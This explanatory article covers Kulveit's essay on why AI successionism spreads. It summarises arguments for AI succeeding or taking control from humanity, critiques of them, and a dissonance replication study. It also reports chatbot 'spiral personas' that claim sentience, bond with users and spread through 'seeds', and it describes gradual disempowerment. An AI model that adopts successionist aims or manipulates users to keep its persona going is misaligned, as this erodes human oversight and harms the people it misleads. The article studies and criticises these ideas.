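# Jan Kulveit's "The Memetics of AI Successionism" and the spread of the idea that AI should succeed humanity

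## What is AI successionism, and who argues for it?

In October 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit published the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Kulveit calls successionism, the view that AI could rightly take humanity's place, "false and dangerous," but he mostly discusses why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He argues that they relieve a painful tension in people who watch AI advance or help to build it.

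AI successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, either as the ruler of the future or as its inhabitants. The name seems to come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who now runs a healthcare start-up. He chose it "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), and used it more narrowly than people do now, to mean expecting machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that.

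Critch needed a word because he was describing a slow catastrophe that people would have to go along with. He put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first human-level AI systems, and dies of it, at about 35%. He saw a further 50% chance that people get through that stage and then gradually cede the economy, until mining, construction, freight and similar industries can sustain machines with no humans involved. He lists six attitudes that could lead a person to go along with this, only some of which involve any admiration for AI: fixation on a short-term business goal, putting the aims of one's own tribe above everyone's survival, anger at humanity's record, readiness to sacrifice humanity for a technologically enhanced future, love for an AI partner, and the feeling that AIs are our children.

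Later writers mostly use "successionists" to mean the admirers. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". They therefore think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values, that is, to make its aims and behaviour match what people intend or care about.

### Who steers, and who is there at all

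"Replacing humanity" can mean two things, and people who accept one of them may be appalled by the other.

Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future. In a mild version, a country might give part of its administration to AI systems that nobody can bribe, and keep a human leader to check the overall strategy. In the strong version, people should not make major decisions, perhaps not even about their own lives.

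Experiential successionism holds that a universe in which only AIs have experiences, with no humans or other organic creatures, would still be good, and possibly better than any human future.

Either kind of succession is easy to imagine without the other. Ten billion people could live comfortably in a world where machines write the laws and command the armies. Or people could choose, over a couple of centuries, to leave AI descendants instead of having babies, while humans kept making every decision until the last of them died. Whether AIs can feel anything also matters very differently to the two views. If they feel nothing, the experiential successionist has recommended a future without any experience, whereas contented people governed by unfeeling machines would still have experiences.

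Handover is a strong form of control successionism and does not require the experiential kind. In a handover, humans survive but deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of society, and "handoverism" is support for doing so. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, defends something close to this under the name "handoff", in which the AIs given control pursue the good. One worry is that such AIs would build a world alien to us. The essay responds that the future will probably fall far short of its potential anyway, so handoff only has to do better than that, and that human values will shift over long periods whoever is in charge. It adds that, on many philosophical theories, what is objectively valuable is what we ourselves would want if we reflected ideally. It also proposes a bargain in which present-day values govern our own region of space and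 the distant remainder is used to produce as much value as possible. This proposal does not call for humans to disappear, but it does depend on the AIs keeping to terms that humans, having given up control, might have no means to enforce.

### The case for succession

The gentlest argument for AI succession is that machines would be our descendants. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who is less alarmed than many because he considers future machines our progeny, "mind children" who are "ourselves in more potent form". The argument has some force, because every generation gives way to the next, and parents do not usually regard this as a disaster, since something of them carries on. Much of what carries on is knowledge, language and ambition, none of which needs genes. If that is the inheritance that matters, machines can receive it as well as babies can. A researcher at a major AI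 company made a more recent version of the argument to Vox over drinks, saying that because AIs learned from human text, the human spirit would live on in them even if no humans did.

Critch, who has met people who think this way, answers that developing AI does not require sacrificing anybody. Children usually share the world with their parents for decades. Moravec's phrase doesn't specify what happens to the people alive when the machines mature, since parents may enjoy a long retirement or be forced out by their children.

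Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through reward), shares the family feeling but puts an argument about power in front of it. He set it out in four steps for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should run.
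2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, though he means succession to AI or to "augmented humans", which is a wider category than AI alone.

Patel accepted all four steps. The claim about resources and power is the most open to challenge, because it assumes that intelligence turns into power regardless of how people design the systems and what their institutions permit. Humanity lacks a common viewpoint, but countries that agree on little else have still restricted some technologies. Even if the whole argument holds, it shows only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. Sutton himself acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly.

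Sutton gives separate reasons to be glad about succession, and asks people to take "the point of view of the universe." In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things that can themselves design. Until now, he says, every intelligent being has been a replicator. Parents can make a child without knowing how its mind works, whereas the makers of a designed mind understand it and so can change it on purpose. This description fits today's AI poorly. As Patel pointed out, power may soon pass to entities that people do not fully understand, and in that respect today's systems are more like children than like designed objects such as bridges.

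Sutton thinks we can choose whether to call AIs our offspring or recoil from them. Patel replied that kinship guarantees very little, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily leave the world to a generation of them. He suggested treating AI as a good parent treats a child, by instilling honesty and integrity without planning its career. Sutton wondered whether there were any universal values to instil, then offered his own principle that change should be voluntary.

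The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also argues it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave at UCLA in February 2026, he extended this argument to politics. He said people should avoid fear-based centralised control of AIs and of one another, and should meet the next step in the universe's development with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

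Sutton wants living humans to look after their families, pursue their own goals, and give up the sense of entitlement that comes from having been here first. He does not call for their removal. But his condition that change be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If succession is coming because nobody can speak for humanity, then nobody can consent to it on humanity's behalf.

The movement's best-known accusation is "speciesism", which Google co-founder Larry Page made against Elon Musk in 2015, according to Vox, because Musk rejected his view that we should let digital minds take over. This account of a private quarrel is second-hand and doesn't include what Page wanted for people already alive. The term comes from animal ethics, where it means giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. People who extend it to machines argue that if an AI can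 suffer and flourish, preferring humans because they consist of cells is the same prejudice. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and has likewise written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

To justify succession, however, one must claim that AIs' lives would be worth more than ours, not just that AIs deserve equal treatment. A rule against discounting an AI's interests also forbids discounting a human's, and it doesn't permit either group to displace the other.

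Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market-research firm Emerj, hopes for an AI he calls a "worthy successor", one valuable enough that humanity should be content to give way to it. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes a definition of such an entity as one that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and therefore in moral value.

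Dan Faggella explains his reasoning in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with the technology journalist John Koetsier. He argues that amino acids led to cells, then to fish with legs, and then to people, with experience growing richer along the way, and that there is presumably as much room above us as below. Anyone who is glad that the process did not end with the fish therefore has some reason to hope that it will not end with us. Vox reports that at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, Faggella described consciousness as a flame and humanity as only the torch now carrying it, so if AI could carry the flame further, perhaps we should let it.

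Whether one accepts this depends on whether value can be compared without taking anyone's point of view. Samuel, in the same article, argues that it can't, because value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Faggella mentions a friend, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for whom even splendid posthuman experience would not count, because he cares that his own consciousness and his children's line continue. A successionist can fairly answer that people already make such comparisons when they rank a chimpanzee's life above a worm's. But extending that ranking far above the human level requires a measure that still works there, and the obvious candidates fail. Ranking by complexity, for example, would put random noise at the top under a standard mathematical definition. Faggella says that what ought to grow is "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza,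 but naming it does not by itself provide a way to choose between two futures.

Faggella is in less of a hurry for AI to succeed humanity than his reputation suggests. He sorts opinions on a grid by their goal and how they would reach it. The goal can be to preserve humanity as it is, to enhance it while keeping a human core, or "ascension" to something far beyond it. The means can be strict control, international collaboration or no regulation. Faggella places himself at ascension through collaboration, but told Koetsier that it may make sense to stop for a while at the stage with a human core. He does not believe that the first strong AI to come out of an arms race would be a worthy successor.

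He is the most specific of the four about what would happen to living humans, and the bleakest. He expects humanity to "attenuate", and thinks we would have about as much say in the world that follows as goldfinches have in criminal law. The best he hopes for is that the successor uploads our minds into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and lets us live through a trillion years of simulated bliss. This might take six hours of outside time, after which the greater intelligence would find a more productive use for the hardware. He calls this charity, though nothing in his definition of a worthy successor requires it to be charitable towards us. He spoke to Sutner of "a nice way of bowing out", and doubted that we would have much control over it.

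### An objection to the word

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that most adherents of Silicon Valley's dominant worldview want posthumans to supplant our biological species, though many of them reject AI successionism. The posthumans they have in mind are people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds, rather than machines built from scratch that displace us. If journalists write only about machines displacing us, readers will suppose that nobody in the industry is working to replace our species with transformed humans.

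*Why I am not a successionist* uses a comparison to explain why many people feel a difference between evolving into a successor and being replaced by one. Humans descend from apes, and few of us think of that as a crime against the apes. But suppose chimpanzees had farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. Even if the llamas were admirable, the chimpanzees would have lost something that our ape ancestors did not lose by slowly evolving into us.

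Torres thinks the contrast matters less than it seems, because ordinary humans disappear in both cases. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that we must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Some people want posthumans to live alongside humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view. Torres finds coexistence wholly implausible and sees no reason why superior beings would keep feeding a useless species that takes up space and resources.

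That may be a good prediction, and an uncomfortable one for supporters of handover too, but someone who expects enhanced and unenhanced people to live side by side may be naive without wanting extinction. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist", which confuses what people hope for with the feared result. The complaint about vocabulary is better supported. Sutton's "succession" explicitly includes augmented humans, and Vox found that some guests at Faggella's symposium did not call themselves successionists, and that the guests included transhumanists who hope to keep some version of humanity going.

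### Memes, fitness and dissonance

Kulveit asks why these arguments spread, which is a separate question from whether they are sound and needs different terms. A meme, in his sense, is an idea, story or phrase that people copy from one another, such as the advice to feed a cold and starve a fever. A memeplex is a group of memes that spread together and support one another. In many religions, for instance, belief in an afterlife gives people a reason to follow the rules of conduct, and a duty to convert others spreads both.

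Memetic fitness is how well an idea spreads and persists, whether or not it is true. In reply to a reader, Kulveit gives the example of the rule that drivers stop at a red light, which is everywhere because it is useful and because parents and the state teach it. A chain letter spreads because it includes an instruction to send it on. Neither an idea's popularity nor a good explanation of that popularity is enough to show whether the idea is right.

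Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs, or a belief and a course of action, that conflict. A smoker who knows that cigarettes kill can end the discomfort by quitting, but it is easier to remember a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety, and smokers share stories like that. Kulveit sees a similar conflict in people who build advanced AI, most of whom know the argument that it could end in catastrophe but work on it anyway.

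## How does Kulveit explain the appeal of succession ideas?

Kulveit's explanation starts with individual psychology and rests on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce the error in its predictions. In this theory, a person's brain guesses what is in the room around them and compares the guess with signals from the eyes and ears. It then either corrects the guess or acts to reduce the mismatch, for example by turning the head for a better look.

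Ideas we pick up from other people can help with this. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit gives the examples of learning which dark clouds bring rain, which improves prediction, and learning how to hit a rock so that it breaks, which gives some control over events. An idea can also explain away an observation that clashes with a firm belief. People have a reason to keep an idea that does any of these things, but an idea can explain something away without being accurate.

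### How a conflict between beliefs becomes an error

It isn't obvious that a clash between "I am a good person" and "my work is dangerous" is a prediction error, because neither is a signal from the eyes or ears. A reader asked Kulveit whether treating it as one was a standard part of the theory or his own extension, and he replied that it was fairly mainstream. In his sketch, the brain's model of the world has layers, and most of them predict the contents of another layer rather than raw sensation. If two higher models make contradictory predictions about a middle layer, and the person cannot simply drop one of them, at least one prediction will be wrong whatever that layer contains.

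Kaaronen (2018), in *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, develops a version of this idea in detail. He imagines a picnicker who feels raindrops and revises her expectation of a sunny afternoon with little discomfort. But "it is raining" also conflicts with "I dislike rain and avoid it", which comes closer to real discomfort. Kaaronen concludes that cognitive dissonance is always a prediction error, but that most prediction errors never feel like dissonance. The ones that do are persistent and high in the hierarchy, near a person's beliefs about who they are. Kaaronen published the idea seven years before Kulveit used it, though "fairly mainstream" may overstate its acceptance. Kaaronen knew of almost no earlier attempt to combine the two theories, and his article compares them without testing the combination.

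Kaaronen also revives an old formula from Leon Festinger, the psychologist who proposed dissonance theory in the 1950s. If D is the sum of all the dissonances involving some belief or action, and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, then

magnitude of dissonance = D / (D + C)

A person can therefore feel better without removing any conflict. A smoker might have three troubling thoughts about cigarettes and one comforting one, all of equal weight, which gives a magnitude of dissonance of 3/4. Five more comforting thoughts lower it to 3/9, though the cigarettes are as dangerous as before.

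Festinger's most famous case was a cult that expected a flood to end the world on a particular day in December. Members had sold their possessions and quit their jobs. When no flood came, their leader announced that the group had spread so much goodness that God had spared the Earth. In Kaaronen's reading, they preserved a high-level belief by adding new lower-level beliefs. Only this small group faced the conflict, so its solution was of no use to anyone else. Kulveit is interested in what happens when many people share the same conflict and can hear one another's solutions.

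### Five tensions and a story to relieve them

When many people feel the same mental conflict, they readily accept an idea that relieves it, whether or not the idea is true or good for them. Kulveit calls this "fertile ground". Somebody might design such an idea deliberately, but he thinks people more often recombine and alter ideas in their own heads and then say them aloud. Only a few of these ideas catch on. He compares the process to a search running in many minds at once, which mostly reuses existing material. He is confident that if the dissonance is strong enough, some ideology will emerge to relieve it, and that the only open question is which one. He doesn't say how to measure "strong enough", so the claim is hard to test in advance.

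Kulveit doesn't think all ideas spread this way. He applies this explanation to successionism partly because he rules out others. In his view, successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, handle physical objects or coordinate with other people, and its ingredients, such as misanthropy, which is unattractive, seem too weak to explain its spread on their own.

The tensions he has in mind are these:

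- The builder's dilemma. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, which is hard for people who speed up AI while knowing the argument for danger: minds far more powerful than ours would be hard to control and would probably not produce a future we would like.
- Sadness at obsolescence. Even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, superior machines would make human achievement and agency count for less, and people grieve for this in advance.
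- Dread of catastrophe. Thinking about a future with nothing of value in it is painful, so people look for ways to play the possibility down or see it differently.
- Fear of the wrong side of history. People want to be on the winning side, which pushes them to embrace whatever looks bound to happen.
- Faith in progress. A few centuries of growing prosperity have taught people that technology makes life better, and this sits badly with the claim that one technology could end it.

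A reader objected that only a small minority both work on AI and accept that it is dangerous. Kulveit answered that the objection applies only to the builder's dilemma, and that he would bet some of the five affect far more than a minority of people. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people socially close to the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and to grow as AGI gets nearer.

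A story that relieved all five tensions would have to portray the people who build AI as heroes, history as on their side, and the outcome as good. Successionism is one candidate, though Kulveit says it is a less common one. More popular justifications are that it is better if the good guys build AGI, that people must be close to the work to make it safer, or that the risk isn't that high.

These rivals mainly address the builder's dilemma. Superhuman AI would make human achievement obsolete whether a careful or a careless company built it, and "the risk isn't that high" may become harder to believe as the systems improve. Successionism has an advantage over them that Kulveit does not spell out. A convert can keep believing every prediction in the argument for danger, including that humans will lose control, and change only their opinion of the result.

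### The raw materials

Kulveit sorts the ideas available for such a story into four groups. The ideas in one group devalue humanity. His example is Faggella's tweet that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". If people are cruel and irrational and their lives are full of suffering, their obsolescence seems less sad and their extinction less frightening. Kulveit thinks collective guilt about animals and the environment can have the same effect if someone concludes that it would only be fair for a better-behaved species to replace us.

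Other ideas raise the standing of the successor, such as Moravec and Sutton's description of AIs as our children and the charge that preferring humans is speciesism. Kulveit suggests that this charge is persuasive to Western audiences because many of them grew up with civil-rights activists as heroes.

Kulveit's most elaborate example is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which Verdon wrote under the name Beff Jezos to set out the principles of effective accelerationism. Verdon starts with "dissipative adaptation", a physics hypothesis about how life began, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and so preserve and copy itself. He infers that the universe favours whatever captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. He sees evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of this process, and argues that people should help it along in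 obedience to the "will of the universe". He is not worried that our successors will feel nothing, because he thinks unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

Anyone who accepts this can stop dreading an empty universe and see building AI as a service to it. But even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, not what we should want. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could go to younger living things. Kulveit's explanation is that questions of value are so hard that philosophers can make almost any conclusion sound plausible, and that most people can't tell sophisticated reasoning from sophisticated nonsense.

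Narratives of inevitability most directly address the fear of being on the wrong side of history. Kulveit quotes Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay on the website of their company, Mechanize. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can obstruct but not redirect. As evidence, they cite inventions made independently by different people. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They also argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but many stockpiled nuclear weapons because nothing could replace those. They expect AI that does whole jobs without people to offer a similarly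 irreplaceable advantage, and conclude that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it.

This also eases the builder's dilemma, since a person who only hastens the inevitable has done little harm. The argument is weaker here than it looks, because Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and a delay would matter a good deal to anyone who thinks that making AI safe takes time. They want machines to take over all jobs and expect people to gain longer lives and richer experience as a result, but they do not call for humanity's replacement. Their essay is raw material for successionism because someone else could apply its image of the stream to the human species.

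Kulveit's last group is the celebration of power, which he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists, artists who glorified speed and struggle. He points out that *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, paraphrases the Futurist leader Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Kulveit thinks popular culture has reduced fascism to cartoon villainy, so people no longer recognise its ideas in modern language. He doesn't say which tension this group relieves, but it plausibly helps with the builder's dilemma, because a person who admires conquest can dismiss their misgivings as weakness.

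Andreessen is an awkward example, however. Fortune (2023) quotes his line "We are not victims, we are conquerors", where "we" refers to human beings, described in the previous sentence as "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Fortune also notes that he expects humans and AI to live in symbiosis. A successionist could share his admiration for strength, but would have to apply it to machines instead of humans.

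### From conflict to conversion

An engineer at an AI company might read the case that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and find no flaw in it. She also thinks of herself as someone whose work helps people, and the two beliefs conflict about whether her work does any good. Quitting would resolve the conflict, but she would lose her salary, most of her friends and the most interesting problems she has ever worked on. So she tells herself that her company is more careful than its rivals, which reassures her for a year or two.

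Then the company's model starts writing better code than she does, and the company's carefulness doesn't comfort her about that. Over lunch a colleague remarks that AIs are our children, and she finds that the thought helps. She reads that somebody would build them anyway, and that favouring humans is a prejudice. In Festinger's formula, C has now grown while D is unchanged. Later D shrinks as well, because someone who thinks that parents ought to let go no longer sees a conflict between "we will lose control" and "I am doing good". When a new recruit confesses to the same worries, she passes the thought on, which is the step that matters for its memetic fitness.

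The engineer is invented. Kulveit quotes people who voice these ideas but does not follow any of them through such a change of mind, so his account remains a hypothesis. It also requires that distress about AI come before the attraction to succession, so it would not explain someone who took to the idea cheerfully and had never worried about AI.

### When machines carry the ideas

Kulveit thinks AI is changing how ideas spread, because language models, and not only people, can now repeat ideas, vary them and argue for them. He focuses on personas, the characters a model plays in conversation. Without moderation, the personas that last are those that get people to keep them going, by claiming to be conscious, forming an emotional bond or arousing protective instincts. AI companies push the other way because they want products that seem harmless and content to serve. He placed Anthropic's then-recent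 Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 somewhere in between, since they would grant that succession was possible in theory while stressing the protection of humans.

The oddest evidence comes from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), for which Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same investigation, reports that people were posting on behalf of AIs that claimed to be sentient and kept returning to a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral" and recursion. Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* describes these "spiral personas" as spreading between users and models through "seeds" and "spores", pieces of text that bring the character back in a new conversation.

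Spiral personas seldom call for humanity's replacement. Kulveit says they tend to promote partnership between humans and AI and grand theories of history, and that they depend on convincing people that they deserve moral consideration. That appeal for moral consideration overlaps with the part of successionism that raises the successor's standing, and he expects ideas about AI consciousness and AI rights to spread more easily as a result. He calls the overall effect unclear. Searching Reddit for strange accounts can show that they exist, but it doesn't reliably measure how many people they influence.

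Kulveit was concerned about AIs as carriers of ideas before he wrote his essay on successionism. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. These systems have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run. In culture, an idea that badly damaged the people who held it tended to vanish when their community lost out to others. Ideologies hostile to all humans were therefore unlikely to last long enough to cause the most harm they could. That limit no longer holds if AIs can keep an ideology going.

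Kulveit and colleagues expect ideas that AIs can easily understand and transmit, or that benefit AI systems, to gain an advantage. They also expect culture to change faster, leaving people less time to learn which new ideas are dangerous. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. They say the harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human writing without anyone planning it.

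Kulveit returned to the argument in a talk he posted in February 2026, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the vision easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved within a year or so. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed the community that believed it.

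Kulveit compares the spread of culture to the spread of disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly, which limits how deadly it can become. But this limit applies only to the species the virus depends on. If it lives mainly in one animal and occasionally infects another, it can be lethal to the second without hurting its own spread. Humans would be like the second animal if culture came to spread mainly among AIs.

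The Xhosa case supports this less firmly than Kulveit suggests. A reader pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, so the people outlived the belief. The belief may have died out simply because its promise visibly failed. An idea that no longer needs humans to spread also wouldn't necessarily harm them; it could just as well be irrelevant to them. Kulveit himself doubts that people will destroy themselves outright, as the Xhosa nearly did. He thinks people are more likely to adopt ideas that lead them to put resources into spreading those ideas through AI. When a reader asked for concrete cases, Kulveit's first example was people coming to believe that AIs are our rightful successors and handing over resources to them.

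Kulveit expects human disempowerment to "feel fine" from the inside, because by then our culture would make it look like moral progress. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the same thought. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but they may never feel a loss if culture has changed what they want. Boycotts and elections would then be of little use, and Sahoo wants regulators to approve new kinds of cultural AI before their release. Kulveit makes a similar point about voting when he says that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. People who had changed their minds for good reasons would presumably feel fine too, and neither Kulveit nor Sahoo offers a way to tell that case from a captured culture.

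## Do his explanation and his proposed defences hold up?

Most of the objections to Kulveit's account come from readers' comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, and he answered several of them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, agrees that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but he downvoted the essay. He objects that Kulveit mixes a general theory of how ideologies spread with an attack on one ideology. He compares this to teaching people about cognitive biases with Republicans as the main example. Republican readers would presumably stop listening, and others might conclude that bias is a Republican problem.

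Ngo also considers it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He wanted three posts: an account of memeplexes neutral enough for both sides to accept, then a rebuttal of successionism, and then a discussion of why it spreads. He would have accepted a single post that covered these in the same order.

His most damaging point is that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. One reader more or less began that essay when he wondered whether believing in a very high chance of doom was the comfortable belief for him, because further bad news then hardly hurts and he can try his best without feeling that the fate of the universe depends on whether he is good enough. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they have a secret of enormous importance.

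Kulveit partly agreed, accepting that he could have used several examples. But he said that readers tend not to see the point of an abstract account without a case study, and that any single example would have been controversial because explaining the memetics of almost any ideology tends to weaken it. He also called the "doom memeplex" interesting and said he had notes for a piece about it, but he thought others had already covered it well for LessWrong's readers.

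Ngo is right about fairness, and the concession doesn't fully repair the essay. If comfort can explain fear of AI as well as it explains enthusiasm for AI, then that explanation isn't evidence against either view. Kulveit could still be right about successionists, because two opposed beliefs can both be comforting. But he needs separate arguments for calling successionism false, and he leaves those to an appendix.

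### When the origin of a belief matters

Another critic thinks that Kulveit's method would discredit almost any belief, since we could dismiss any view by assuming that people hold it because it relieves tension and never because they reasoned well. The critic also thinks that most successionists reached their view largely by thinking about value, consciousness and the long-run future, and less because it comforted them.

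The critic comes close to accusing Kulveit of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false solely by where it came from. Suppose a man dreams that his train leaves at nine and believes it. The dream is a terrible source, but the train may still leave at nine, and he would need to check the timetable to find out.

The origin of a belief does affect how much evidence we get from the fact that somebody holds it. If the man would have had the same dream whatever the timetable said, his wife can learn nothing about trains from his confidence. Similarly, if engineers at AI companies would come to welcome succession whether or not it was good, the number who welcome it is not evidence that it is good. This doesn't affect Sutton's four-step argument, because anyone can examine the steps without knowing what he felt when he wrote them. An AI safety researcher's belief that AI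 is dangerous should also count for less as evidence, because the researcher's job depends on AI being dangerous.

Kulveit avoids the crude form of the fallacy because he says he is setting aside whether the claims are true. His reply to the critic is less careful. He says close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that people with some competence in philosophy who look at the reasons see clear mistakes. His impression is that people who think rigorously about the future usually end up with some mixture of transhumanism, uncertainty about the foundations of ethics, and a belief that AI is a big deal.

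Kulveit offers no count of philosophers, and few of them may have considered the question. Even if the arguments are bad, that wouldn't show that distress produced the belief, because people reason badly about many things that don't upset them. To show that the arguments are bad, he has to answer them, as Ngo asked him to do first.

### Other routes to the same belief

One reader agreed with most of the essay but accused Kulveit of assuming that other minds work like his own. This reader thinks most successionists trusted technology to make life better, never seriously considered the downside, and so never felt the fear or sadness that Kulveit describes. Kulveit counts faith in progress as a source of tension, but people whose faith is strong enough may never take the argument for danger seriously enough to feel that tension.

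The reader who found doom comfortable asked how much would be lost by dropping memetics and talking only about motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what we want to be true. He also doubted Kulveit's theory that the conflict is between two predictions. People want to be the hero of the story, so the conflict looks more like one between a prediction and a desire. Motivated reasoning would explain why an engineer prefers a flattering belief but not why so many engineers choose the same one, which Kulveit's account of copying helps to explain.

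People may mostly resign themselves to AI takeover. One commenter compared it to death, which people handle by accepting it as inevitable, by avoiding the subject, or by deciding that it gives life meaning. Kulveit writes mainly about the last response, but the commenter expected acceptance to be the most common. Another reader objected to calling acceptance a distortion, since we are going to die. That objection is weaker for AI, because nobody knows that takeover is inevitable.

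Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by surveying the same people for several years, starting before they took jobs in AI. Kulveit should expect the people most distressed about AI at the start to be the most likely to become successionists, and their distress to fall once they do. If the first reader is right, future converts would begin with little distress and a lot of faith in technology. To detect resignation, researchers would need to ask separately how likely succession is and how good it would be, since a resigned person would call it likely but not good. To test whether copying matters, they could compare people with equally strong motives but different friends. If motive alone explains conversion, people who rarely meet successionists should convert about as often as people who meet them regularly.

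Kulveit predicts that successionists will be more common inside AI companies than outside. Finding this pattern would be weak evidence for his explanation, because it would also appear if people who already liked the idea were more eager to apply for jobs there.

### Does discomfort change minds?

The builder's dilemma resembles the "induced-compliance" experiment, which psychologists have studied for decades. In it, a person writes an argument for something they disagree with and then reports their opinion of it. According to the usual version of dissonance theory, people who feel they chose to write can't blame anyone else for the inconsistency, so they relieve their discomfort by moving their opinion towards what they wrote. People who were told to write have an excuse, so their opinions should move less. An engineer who fears AI but freely works on it is like the people who felt they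 had a choice.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this idea so far. Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, nearly all of them students, and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. Some students then wrote arguments for the rise after being reminded that they were free to refuse. Others wrote such arguments after being told to. A comparison group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the rise should happen, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9.

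| What students wrote | Average support for the policy | Average discomfort while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, by choice | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| Suggestions about other policies | 2.14 | 1.87 |

Freedom to refuse made almost no difference. The standard measure of effect size, d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was −0.03 for choice against instruction. It was 2.40 in the 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model, which had ten people in each group. The students did notice the freedom. Those with a choice rated their ability to decline at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for those without.

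Writing the arguments made students slightly more favourable to the policy, whether or not they had chosen to write them (d = 0.26 for those who chose, compared with students who wrote about other policies). It also made them feel more uncomfortable and more conflicted. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change of opinion, because among the students who chose to argue for the policy, those who felt worst about doing so ended up less favourable to it. Vaidis and colleagues note that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

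This is a problem for Kulveit's explanation, in which discomfort drives the change. Self-persuasion would fit a different account, in which AI workers come to believe what they regularly tell investors, recruits and journalists. But writing about tuition fees for five minutes is very different from spending a career on something that might kill everyone, and the experiment can't rule out that much greater discomfort works differently.

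Defenders of dissonance theory have disputed the result. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that students writing on instruction still felt moderately free, and so may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that in nine earlier studies the supposedly unfree group felt even freer, yet psychologists took the results as support for the theory. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. But this is a correlation, and students with strong views may both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to persuade.

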